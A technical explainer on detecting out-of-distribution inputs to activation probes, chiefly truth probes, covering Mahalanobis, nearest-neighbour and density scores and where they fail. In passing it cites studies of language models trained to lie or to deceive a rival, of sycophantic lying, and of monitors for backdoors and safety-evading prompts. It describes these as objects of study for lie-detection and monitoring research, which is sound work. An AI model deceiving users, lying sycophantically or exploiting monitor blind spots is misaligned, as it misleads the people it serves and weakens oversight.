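# Flagging out-of-distribution inputs to activation probes with distance and density scores

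## Why a probe needs a warning when sentences take an unfamiliar form

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal state to predict a property of the text the model is processing, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. Researchers train probes on labelled examples, and a probe can give wrong answers on inputs unlike those examples. One proposed remedy is to also compute a distance or density score, which measures how far a new input lies from the training examples, and to withhold the probe's answer when the input is too far away. This is a form of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which identifies inputs that come from a different distribution than some reference data.

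An input can differ from the training examples in its subject, its type of text, or only its grammar. It is an open question whether distance and density scores detect a change in grammar alone.

### Activations and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these vectors, and each update mixes in information only from earlier tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. Because the first word's activation contains no information about the rest of the sentence, most probes use the activation of the last token, often the full stop.

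A linear probe has one weight for each of those numbers. For an activation x, a weight vector w and a constant b, it computes

score = w·x + b

where w·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the score into a probability: a score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 3 becomes 0.95, and −3 becomes 0.05. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far x lies along it. When the labels are "true" and "false", researchers call w a truth direction.

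*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why a simple linear probe might be able to tell true statements from false ones. It describes a one-layer toy model trained on data in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false near false, so telling the two apart helps the model predict the next words. The model first memorised individual facts and only later came to separate true from false along a line.

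Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found evidence that the structure their probes detect is in the language model and not created by the probes. The probes reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the trained Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 after the researchers replaced the model's weights with random ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is here the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means that the probe separates the two groups very well but scores false statements higher than true ones.

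### From "Paris is in France" to "Paris is not in Australia"

A truth probe might be trained on true and false affirmative statements (for example, "The city of Paris is in France") and then applied to a negation ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"), a conjunction ("It is the case both that the city of Paris is in France and that the city of Dortmund is in Germany") and a conditional ("If Paris is in France, then Paris is in Europe"). The grammatical patterns are new but the geography is much the same, so anyone who can judge the plain statement can judge the others.

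Early probes trained to tell true statements from false ones could handle a new topic but often failed on negated sentences. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported in 2023 that probes trained on several topics still worked on a topic left out of training. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt those probes, which were small nonlinear neural networks, on Meta's LLaMA 30b. On scientific facts, which were not in the training data, the probes got 81 to 83% right, depending on the layer. On negations of such facts, they got 37 to 41%. For statements about companies, negation lowered accuracy from 72–77% to 43–56%. About half the negated statements were true, so five of the six probes did worse than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative versions of the test statements to the training data, along with negations from the other topic,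 but accuracy still reached only 53 to 63%.

A probe that had merely lost the signal would score near chance, but an accuracy of 37% is below chance, which means the probe relies on a feature that is somewhat negatively correlated with truth when a sentence contains the word "not".

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggest that a probe meant to detect truth might instead track what they call "close association". Beijing and China are closely associated, and in plain statements about cities, association coincides with truth. But the negated statement "Beijing is not in China" contains the same pair and is false. Similarly, the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a plain city statement correlates with its truth at 0.85, but for negated city statements the correlation is −0.63. Training a probe only on affirmative statements therefore provides no way to separate the two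 properties. Training on city statements together with their negations improved transfer, mostly because the probes did better on negated statements about another topic.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), reward training taught language models to answer an ally truthfully and deceive a rival. The answer the task prescribes is the true one on ally trials and the opposite on rival trials, so a probe fitted only on ally trials can't distinguish truth from what the task prescribes. Such a truth probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, compared with 1.000 for a probe fitted on both kinds of trial. The activations still contained the truth, but the first probe had used the wrong part of them.

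Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, put the negation failure into a formula. They approximate the activation of a statement as

x ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the statement's dataset, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative and −1 for a negation. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P is a "polarity-sensitive" one, which points towards truth for affirmatives and away from it for negations. Put this into the probe, write G for w·t_G and P for w·t_P, and the score becomes

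(w·μ + b) + τ·(G + p·P)

Both terms help in affirmatives, so training on affirmatives alone gives w a share of each. In negations the two terms have opposite signs. Suppose, for illustration, that G is 1, P is 3 and the first bracket is zero. A true affirmative scores 4 and gets a probability of 0.98. A true negation scores −2 and gets 0.12, while a false negation gets 0.88. If negations have a different average μ, the first bracket also shifts all their scores by the same amount. This doesn't change their ranking, and so doesn't change the AUROC, but it puts the cut-off between "true" and "false" in the wrong place. Bürger and colleagues found that affirmatives and negations need slightly different constants.

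When the training data include both polarities, affirmative and negated, the fit can separate t_G from t_P. On LLaMA3-8B, the general direction t_G had an AUROC of 0.98 across both polarities. It also worked on conjunctions, disjunctions and German translations, which were not in the training data. *Social Priors* (2026) applies the same method to Qwen3-32B and reports an AUROC of 1.0 within each polarity.

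### How much depends on the layer and the model

This failure depends on the layer. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the directions separating true from false for statements and for their negations were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, then aligned. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) tested this at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the probe from the running example. From layer 4 on, the probe was almost perfect on plain city statements. On negations, its AUROC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10, but it did well by the middle layers. The two directions that Bürger and colleagues identified account for the change. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general one about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and after that the general one explained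 more. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, so their two directions seem to describe the model halfway through a computation.

The size of the language model also affects whether a probe transfers to a new sentence form. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the matching negations, for six topics and eight Llama models. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. Bao and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency Levinstein and Herrmann had blamed on probing methods came from the language model. They also trained probes on all the atomic statements, meaning single claims without "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, these probes transferred to conjunctions and disjunctions on every topic, though less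 well to disjunctions on three of the six.

This is real counter-evidence, but "success" in these tests means only an AUROC above 0.5, which a poor probe can reach. The atomic statements also included negations, so the result for conjunctions does not apply to a probe trained only on affirmatives. Bao and colleagues read the 8B models at layers 12 and 13, in the middle of the transition that Poulis and colleagues mapped, so the result of four topics out of six may reflect the choice of layer as much as the size of the model.

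Negation by itself now looks manageable. A builder can add negations to the training data, read a later layer or use a more capable model. Other sentence forms are harder. Poulis and colleagues found that their city probe did well on conjunctions but much worse on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on a two-city version of this task reached an AUROC of only about 0.6 on the five-city version, and even a probe trained on the five-city version reached only about 0.75.

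*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct across five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the others. The logical set includes statements like "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C". These are the closest any of these experiments comes to the conditional in the running example, but they change the subject matter as well as the grammar. But the same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, where the model drops its own answer to agree with the user. They did no better on simple factual statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, where a true statement counts as the lie. Training on everything at once gave good performance again, so a general direction existed, but training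 on the narrower sets had not found it.

Greater model capability does not solve the problem either. Across 31 open-weight models ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that activation probes performed better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie. The same probes performed much worse on models that researchers had trained to lie.

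In some cases, even a better probe may have little to find. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements with typos, negation, translation and "Yoda" word order ("Much to learn, you still have"), and retrained the probes on each altered version. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, AUROC on simple true/false statements started at 0.96 or higher and fell as perplexity (how improbable the text is under the model) rose. Poor transfer cannot explain the decline, because the probes were trained on the altered text; the separation between true and false statements had itself weakened. For such inputs, withholding the answer may be the only good option.

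### Were the failures confident?

A probe that errs with a probability of 0.55 does little harm, since anyone can see from the score that the prediction is uncertain. Most of these experiments do not show whether the wrong predictions had scores this close to 0.5. Levinstein and Herrmann report accuracy for their supervised probes on negations, while Poulis and colleagues and Ying and colleagues report AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. A probe that gives every false statement 0.51 and every true one 0.49 has an AUROC of 0, as does a probe that gives every false statement 0.99 and every true one 0.01.

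The most direct evidence comes from a second experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann, on contrast-consistent search. This method trains a probe without truth labels, on pairs made of a statement and its negation, so that the two probabilities add up to 1 and lie far apart. At two of the three layers tested, the probes assigned an average probability of truth of 0.97 and 0.99 to affirmatives and 0.04 and 0.01 to negations. Only about half of each group was true, and accuracy was 55 and 57%. The probes had learned to detect the word "not", and their near-certain classifications were wrong almost half the time. The experiment is an imperfect precedent for unfamiliar sentence forms, because the method rewards extreme outputs and the negations were in the training data.

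Bao and colleagues report weaker evidence from ordinary supervised probes. They found that on some tasks that supply a passage to read, worked examples in the prompt improved the ranking but made the probabilities less reliable, and they suspect overconfidence. High confidence on an unfamiliar construction is therefore likely, and the arithmetic above shows how it can arise, since nothing in w·x + b lowers the confidence merely because an input is strange. These studies don't measure how large the effect usually is.

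### What a second score adds

The probe classifies a statement as true or false. A distance or density score indicates whether the training data contained anything similar, by comparing the same activation with a reference set, normally the activations on which the probe was trained. If the score crosses the abstention threshold, the system withholds the probe's answer or sends the case for review. Adding negated sentences to the training data fixes the probe's errors on negation, but the flag is still needed for constructions that nobody thought to add.

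"Unlike the training data" can mean several things, and it helps to vary one sentence. Start from "The city of Paris is in France."

- A *syntactic shift* changes the construction and keeps topic and genre: "The city of Paris is not in France."
- A *topic shift* changes what the text is about: "The enzyme pepsin is in the stomach."
- A *genre shift* changes the kind of text: "lol half my class didnt know paris is in france".

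Negating a sentence adds a word, and a conjunction roughly doubles the sentence's length, so a distance or density score might change because of the extra words rather than the unfamiliar grammar.

Three measures describe how well a flag works. Its AUROC is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher distance score than a random familiar one. The false alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that the threshold flags, and coverage is the share of all inputs that the probe still classifies. For example, given 1,000 plain city statements and 100 negations, a threshold that flags 50 of the plain statements and 40 of the negations has a false alarm rate of 5% and a coverage of about 92%. The probe still classifies the other 60 negations and may well get them wrong.

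A flag can have a high AUROC and still miss many of the inputs it should catch when the threshold is set to give few false alarms, and only such thresholds are useful in practice. *Social Priors* shows this for a truth direction, where the arithmetic is the same. Across 15 models the median AUROC was 0.96, but the direction caught only half of what it should have at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about three quarters at 5%.

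Which kind of shift the score detects matters a great deal for truth probes. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes worked on a new topic but failed on a new sentence construction. In tests by Bürger and colleagues, an ordinary logistic-regression probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements got about 95% right on topics it had never seen. A score that reacts only to topic would therefore hold back answers that are mostly right and let the wrong ones through. The main test of a score is whether it rises when "Paris is in France" becomes "Paris is not in Australia", and not only when the text turns to enzymes or starts to look like a tweet.

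## How the distance and density scores are computed

All of these scores follow the same recipe. For a truth probe trained on plain statements about cities, it goes like this:

1. Choose a layer and a token position in the language model.
2. Run every training statement through the model and store the activation at that position. The stored activations are the reference set.
3. Fit a summary of the reference set, such as its mean and spread, or simply keep all the activations.
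4. For a new statement, take the activation at the same layer and position, and compute how far it lies from the summary or from the stored activations.

No step requires examples of unfamiliar constructions. The abstention threshold is set after the fit, using the scores of held-out familiar statements.

### Choosing the layer and the token

The obvious activation to score is the one the probe reads, because the score then describes the same vector that the probe multiplies by w. But an unfamiliar construction may stand out more clearly at another layer. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) computed a separate score at each layer of an image classifier. Early layers often separated familiar from OOD images better than the last layer did, so the paper combined the scores in a weighted sum, with weights learned from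 validation examples.

Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, object that learning such weights requires OOD examples, which a builder doesn't have for a construction nobody thought of. They instead average a text's activations over all the layers and score the average. Averaging is possible because every layer of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, produces vectors of the same length. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Mahalanobis*, also combine the layers before scoring, but weight them by importance.

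There is no standard layer for computing these scores in language models. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a filter for unsafe prompts, uses the second-to-last layer. *LPDS* (2026), which scores a model's answers to reworded reasoning problems, uses a layer about two-thirds of the way through, chosen after initial experiments. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the signal of a hidden backdoor was strongest in the middle layers of Llama-3, somewhat later in Qwen and late in Gemma-2, and therefore monitors every layer. The choice of layer also matters for truth probes because the city probe's trouble with negations depended on the layer, so a flag matters more at some layers than at others.

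The scores also depend on which token positions the activations come from. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, average the activations of all the tokens in a text. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, show with a toy example how this can fail. Each familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average out to roughly (0, 0), so no score computed from the average can separate them, although any single token would be enough to tell them apart. Their method learns which tokens to weight. With BBC news articles as the familiar text, it reached an average AUROC of 0.99 on four other collections, compared with 0.88 for Mahalanobis distance on plain averages.

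Averaging also weakens a change confined to a few tokens. If one activation in ten moves, the average moves a tenth as far. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), a failure detector for robot-control models, avoids this by computing a distance for each token position separately and taking the largest.

Most truth probes read the last token, so it is natural to measure distance there too. The input and reference activations must come from exactly matching positions. If every reference activation comes from a full stop and a user leaves the full stop off, the score may compare a noun's activation with those of punctuation, and the distance may rise regardless of how the sentence is constructed.

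### Mahalanobis distance

Let the reference set contain n activations x₁ to xₙ, each a list of d numbers. Their mean and covariance matrix are

μ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ

Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ

where Σᵢ means a sum over the reference set and Σ without a subscript is the matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each of the d numbers, and its other entries record how pairs of numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new activation x is

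D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by how much the reference set varies along it. Take two dimensions, a mean of (0, 0), variances of 4 and 0.25 and no correlation. The formula becomes

D(x) = √(x₁²/4 + x₂²/0.25)

The point (4, 0) has a distance of √(16/4) = 2 standard deviations, and the point (0, 2) has a distance of √(4/0.25) = 4 standard deviations. The point (4, 0) has the smaller distance, even though it is twice as far out in Euclidean terms, because the reference set spreads widely in that direction.

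The same number is also a density score. If the reference set follows a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, the density at x is

p(x) = (2π)^(−d/2) · |Σ|^(−1/2) · e^(−D(x)²/2)

where |Σ| is the determinant of the matrix. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

D(x)² = −2 log p(x) − (d log 2π + log |Σ|)

The squared distance is therefore twice the negative log-density minus a constant that is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by Mahalanobis distance or by negative log-density gives the same order. In the example, |Σ| is 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the constant is 2 log 2π, or about 3.68. The negative log-density is 3.84 at (4, 0) and 9.84 at (0, 2), and doubling each and subtracting 3.68 gives the squared distances, 4 and 16. Many papers drop the square root and still call the result the Mahalanobis distance, or flip the sign so that familiar inputs score high. Neither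 change affects the AUROC, as long as the correct end of the scale is treated as OOD.

### Which directions contribute most

For correlated data, the formula works the same way once the axes are turned to line up with the principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which the reference set varies most, next most and so on. If yᵢ is the displacement from the mean along component i and λᵢ is the variance there,

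D(x)² = Σᵢ yᵢ²/λᵢ

A small displacement along a component adds a lot to the distance when that component's λᵢ is small. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tested whether these components matter. Their network sorted small photographs into ten categories, and the OOD inputs were pictures of house numbers. A classifier got 94.1% of the in-distribution photographs right using only the 9 components with the largest λᵢ, and 20.5% using only the other 503. But the distance detected OOD inputs better with those 503 components, where its AUROC was 0.941, than with the first nine, where it was 0.881. With all 512 it was 0.939.

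So the distance score drew mainly on parts of the activation that the classifier barely used. This is encouraging for probes, because a second score that only repeated the probe's information could hardly help detect the probe's mistakes. But the distance score can also flag an input for a difference that has no effect on the probe's answer.

This pattern does not always hold. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, used OOD photographs that more closely resembled the in-distribution ones. The difference then lay in the 120 directions with the most variance, and the remaining directions obscured it. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, removed the directions with the most or least variance in a range of image models. Some models needed only the highest-variance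 directions, some needed nearly all directions, and one did best with mostly the lowest-variance directions.

### When there are more dimensions than sentences

With d = 4,096, a covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate. A probe's training set might contain 1,000 statements. Once centred on their mean, 1,000 activations span at most 999 directions, so the estimated variance is exactly zero along at least 3,097 others. The matrix therefore has no inverse, and the formula can't be computed without one.

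Even with more examples than dimensions, the fit still underestimates the small variances. The squared distance D² always averages exactly d over the activations used in the fit, but about d·n/(n − d) over new activations from the same Gaussian. With n = 8,192 examples and d = 4,096 dimensions, new sentences from the same distribution average about twice the squared distance of the sentences in the fit, so the threshold has to be set using held-out sentences.

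Builders have four main remedies:

- *Principal component analysis* (PCA) keeps only the directions with the most variance. With few examples, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, kept only the directions whose variance was not zero before computing Gaussian likelihoods.
- *Shrinkage* replaces Σ with (1 − α)Σ + α·s·I, where I is the identity matrix, s is the average variance and α is a number between 0 and 1. Every direction then has some variance.
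- A *diagonal* covariance keeps the 4,096 variances and ignores all correlations, as *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* does.
- *Pooling* estimates one covariance matrix from several groups of examples, each centred on its own mean. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) recommends it when each group has fewer examples than dimensions.

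Each remedy changes what the score can detect. PCA can discard directions that reveal grammatical differences. If the reference set contains only affirmative sentences, and negation moves the activation in a direction along which affirmatives hardly vary, PCA discards that direction. Shrinkage keeps it, but its weight depends on α. Suppose the average variance is 1 and the reference set has no variance in that direction. A displacement of 1 along it then adds 10 to the squared distance if α is 0.1, and 100 if α is 0.01. A standard formula by the statisticians Ledoit and Wolf sets α from the reference data, but it is designed to estimate the covariance matrix accurately, not to improve detection. *TrajGuard* (2026), a detector for prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, combines PCA with shrinkage.

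A diagonal covariance matrix ignores correlations, so the distance doesn't reflect whether an input breaks them. Suppose two numbers each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. With a diagonal matrix, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have a squared distance of 2. With the full matrix, the squared distance is 1.05 for (1, 1) and 20 for (1, −1).

### Separate means for true and false

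A truth probe has labelled training data, and true and false statements form two groups with different means. Lee and colleagues fit one Gaussian to each class but let them all share a covariance matrix. The score is the distance to the nearest class mean:

D_min(x) = min over classes c of √((x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c))

Here Σ measures the spread of the examples around their own class means. *AdaptiveGuard* applies this method to the activations of a language model, with "safe" and "unsafe" as the classes.

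The shared covariance ties the score to the probe. If the two Gaussians are accurate and the classes equally common, the log-odds that a statement is true are

log [P(true | x) / P(false | x)] = ½ (D_false(x)² − D_true(x)²)

The term xᵀΣ⁻¹x appears in both squared distances, so the subtraction removes it and leaves a linear function w·x + b, with w = Σ⁻¹(μ_true − μ_false). That has exactly the form of a linear probe. A statement with squared distances of 1 to the true mean and 7 to the false mean gets log-odds of 3 and a probability of 0.95. So does a statement with squared distances of 101 and 107, although it is far from everything the probe has seen. A linear probe keeps the difference between the two distances and throws away their size, which is what the distance score measures. (Bayesian probes, which keep a spread of plausible weight vectors instead of one, retain some of it.)

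On the task with photographs and house numbers, the classifier's confidence detected 32% of the OOD images at a false alarm rate of 5%, and the Mahalanobis score detected 55%. Lee and colleagues raised this to 96%, their best result, by adding the weighted sum over layers and slightly changing each image's pixels to bring it closer to the nearest class. Words can't be changed by such small amounts, so a text detector can't copy the pixel step directly.

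The class means may matter little. On the same task, Kamoi and Kobayashi fitted one Gaussian to all the classes together and got the same AUROC, 0.939.

### Subtracting the distance to a background

Some directions vary a great deal in any text and say nothing about whether the input is unfamiliar, yet they all add to the sum. Ren and colleagues proposed in 2021 to cancel them with a second Gaussian, which represents a broader background. The relative Mahalanobis distance is

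R(x) = D(x)² − D₀(x)²

where D₀ is the distance to the background Gaussian. A direction in which the reference set and the background have the same mean and variance adds equally to both terms and drops out. Up to a constant, R is twice the logarithm of a likelihood ratio: how much more probable the activation is under the background than under the reference set.

In that paper, the background was the training data with the class labels ignored. The version from the 2022 paper is more useful for a probe. Ren and colleagues fitted the reference Gaussian to 10,000 BBC articles and the background Gaussian to 10,000 documents from C4, a large collection of web text. They also tried a simpler alternative, a logistic regression trained to tell the two collections apart. It detected OOD text about as well but separated slightly unusual texts from very unusual ones less clearly.

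The subtraction seems to help most when the language model has not been trained on the task. In the 2021 experiments with BERT, an older language model, the OOD inputs were requests that a digital assistant did not support. Before fine-tuning, the AUROC was 0.755 for plain distance and 0.920 for relative distance. After fine-tuning on the supported requests, they were about equal, at 0.979 and 0.976. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning removes the uninformative directions. Most activation probes read a model that has not been fine-tuned for the probe's task, which favours relative distance. But in preliminary tests on two language models, Johnston and colleagues found that a simplified relative distance did much worse than plain distance, so they dropped it.

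Using a background can also give some unusual inputs low scores. Suppose a negated city statement has a squared distance of 30 to the reference set and 10 to the web text, where negations are common. Its relative score is the difference, 20. A garbled sentence with distances of 60 and 55 scores only 5. The relative distance is therefore useful for detecting constructions that are common in general but missing from the probe's training data, and can miss those that are rare everywhere.

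### Distance to the nearest neighbours

A single Gaussian describes one cluster of points, but a reference set may form several, for instance one for each topic. *Rainproof* (2022), a study of OOD detection for text generators, found separate clusters in translation models and named the assumption of a single cluster as the main drawback of Mahalanobis distance.

A nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the cloud. It keeps the whole reference set, sorts the stored activations by their Euclidean distance from the new one and returns the distance to the k-th closest:

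r_k(x) = ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖

where x₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest stored activation. Where the reference set is dense, k neighbours lie close by and the score is low.

For example, a reference set might have eight points in two clusters. The left cluster has points at (−6, 0), (−4, 0), (−5, 1) and (−5, −1), and the right cluster is its mirror image across the y-axis. The full set has a mean of (0, 0) and variances of 25.5 along the x-axis and 0.5 along the y-axis. The two points to be scored are (0, 0), in the gap between the clusters, and (5, 0), at the centre of the right cluster.

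| Score | (0, 0), in the gap | (5, 0), inside a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, one Gaussian | 0 | 0.99 |
| Mahalanobis distance to the nearer cluster mean | 7.07 | 0 |
| Distance to 2nd neighbour | 4 | 1 |
| Distance to 5th neighbour | 5.10 | 9 |

The single Gaussian gives the gap the lowest possible score because its mean falls where there is no data. Distance to the second-nearest neighbour ranks the points correctly, and so does using two means with a shared covariance, if each point's cluster is known. Distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour also ranks them incorrectly, because each cluster has only four points and the fifth neighbour of (5, 0) is therefore in the other cluster, 9 units away. Similarly, if a probe's training data include 30 conditionals among thousands of plain statements, any k above about 30 can make a new conditional look unfamiliar.

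Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the score on images with values of k from 1 to 5,000. The best k was 1,000 for ImageNet, which has about 1,000 photographs per category. When they kept a random 1% of the reference set, results barely changed but the best k fell to 10, so k has to grow and shrink with the reference set.

### With and without length normalisation

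Sun and colleagues first divide every activation x by its length ‖x‖, so that only its direction remains. The squared distance between two normalised vectors is 2 − 2 cos θ, so the distance depends only on the angle θ between them.

Normalisation can change which of two inputs is farther from the reference set. Suppose the set contains (10, 0). A new activation at (14, 0) points in the same direction but is 4 units away, while one at (8, 3) points in a different direction and is 3.6 units away. After normalisation the distances are 0 and 0.36. In the image models of Sun and colleagues, familiar images had longer activations than OOD ones, so familiar activations could lie far apart just because of their length. On ImageNet the unnormalised score missed about 99% of the OOD images at a false alarm rate of 5%, and the normalised one missed 38%.

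Length interferes with Mahalanobis distance as well. If the activations of a class follow a Gaussian in many dimensions, nearly all of them have about the same length. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that the lengths varied far more in many image models. Short activations got small distances whether or not they were familiar, so plain black or single-colour images often passed as familiar. At a 5% false alarm rate, one of the stronger classifiers missed 58% of the OOD images, while a somewhat less accurate one whose activation lengths fit a Gaussian missed 31%. Normalising the lengths before fitting μ and Σ improved detection consistently across 44 models.

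Janiak and colleagues turn this on-off choice into a dial. They replace each activation z with

φ_β(z) = z/‖z‖^β

which keeps the direction and changes the length to ‖z‖^(1−β). With β = 0 nothing changes, and with β = 1 every length becomes 1. Two activations with lengths of 100 and 4 get lengths of 10 and 2 when β is 0.5, so their ratio falls from 25 to 5. A negative β exaggerates the difference.

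The best β varied widely between models and between OOD collections, so Janiak and colleagues looked for a way to choose it from familiar data alone. They measure two properties of the reference set. One is its local intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data spread out around a typical point. The other is how steeply the variance within each class falls from the largest principal component to the smallest. Across models, detection had fewer misses when the product of the two was lower. To choose β, they compute this product for β from −2 to 2 and usually take the point where the curve turns.

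At a false alarm rate of 5%, plain Mahalanobis distance missed 37.2% of the OOD images, averaged over twelve models and five OOD collections. Full normalisation missed 36.0% and the chosen β 35.3%. Full normalisation had larger effects on some models, cutting one's misses from 33.5% to 27.8% and raising another's from 35.7% to 38.7%. Relative distance, which had helped so much on BERT, averaged 37.2%, the same as plain distance. All twelve models had been trained on ImageNet, the familiar data, which fits the earlier finding that relative distance loses its advantage once a model has trained on the task.

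These are all vision models, and ImageNet has a thousand categories, while a truth probe has two. A probe builder could compute the same two properties for a language model's activations, but it is unknown whether they would indicate a good β. It is safer to conclude only that normalisation is worth checking for each model.

### Local outlier factor, mixtures and normalizing flows

Clusters can also differ in how tightly packed they are. Suppose plain statements lie about 0.1 apart and conditionals about 2 apart. A new activation at a distance of 1 from the plain statements is ten times as isolated as they are, yet its nearest-neighbour score is lower than that of an ordinary conditional. The local outlier factor corrects for this by comparing the density around the input with the density around its neighbours. For two points a and b, let

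reach(a, b) = the larger of ‖a − b‖ and r_k(b)

The local density at a is 1 divided by the average of reach(a, b) over the k nearest neighbours b of a. The score is

LOF(a) = (average local density of a's neighbours) / (local density of a)

A value near 1 means the input is about as crowded as its neighbours. In the example, the isolated activation scores about 10 and the ordinary conditional scores about 1.

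A Gaussian mixture describes the reference set as several Gaussians, without being told which example belongs to which:

p(x) = Σⱼ πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Σⱼ)

where πⱼ is the share of the data that component j accounts for and N is the Gaussian density. An algorithm called expectation–maximisation fits it by alternating two steps: it works out how probably each example belongs to each component, then refits the components with those probabilities as weights. The score is −log p(x). Distance alone is no longer enough, because the term log |Σⱼ| now differs between components. The price is data. Five components with full covariance matrices have about 42 million numbers to estimate when d is 4,096, so in practice one needs PCA, diagonal matrices or a shared covariance. According to Müller and Hein, attempts to add mixtures to ready-trained models at the scale of ImageNet have so far failed.

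A normalizing flow is more flexible still. It is a neural network f that turns each activation into another vector of the same size and can be run backwards. Training adjusts f until the transformed activations follow a simple distribution q, such as a Gaussian. The density of the original activation follows from the rule for a change of variables:

log p(x) = log q(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f at x. The last term accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes space there. If a one-dimensional f doubles all distances around x, the density at x is twice the density at f(x).

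Flows are more flexible than Gaussians, but the flexibility has helped little so far. When Ren and colleagues replaced Gaussians with flows on a hard image task, the AUROC rose from 0.749 to 0.761 for the plain score but fell from 0.810 to 0.783 for the relative score.

### Data, memory and speed

The practical differences are easiest to compare for a fixed case, here activations of 4,096 numbers and a reference set of 10,000 statements.

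| Score | Numbers stored | Multiplications per input | Data needed | Main setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 17 million | 17 million | more examples than dimensions, or shrinkage or PCA | α, or number of components |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 34 million | 34 million | the same, plus background text | choice of background |
| Nearest neighbour | 41 million | 41 million | enough examples near every familiar input | k |
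| Local outlier factor | 41 million | 41 million | the same | k |
| Mixture of five Gaussians | 84 million | 84 million | several times as much as one Gaussian | number of Gaussians |
| Normalizing flow | the network's weights | depends on the network | enough to train a network | design and training |

Computing these scores takes little work compared with running the language model, which performs about 8 billion multiplications per token if it has 8 billion parameters. The largest single computation is inverting the covariance matrix, which grows with d³ but happens only once. The neighbour score needs more time and memory as the reference set grows, whereas Mahalanobis distance needs the same amount for 10,000 examples as for 10 million. Sampling the reference set removes most of that disadvantage. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues measured 7.0 milliseconds per image without any distance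 score, 10.3 with a search through the full reference set and 7.0 with a search through 1% of it. Mahalanobis distance took 35.8 milliseconds because it compared each image with a thousand class means.

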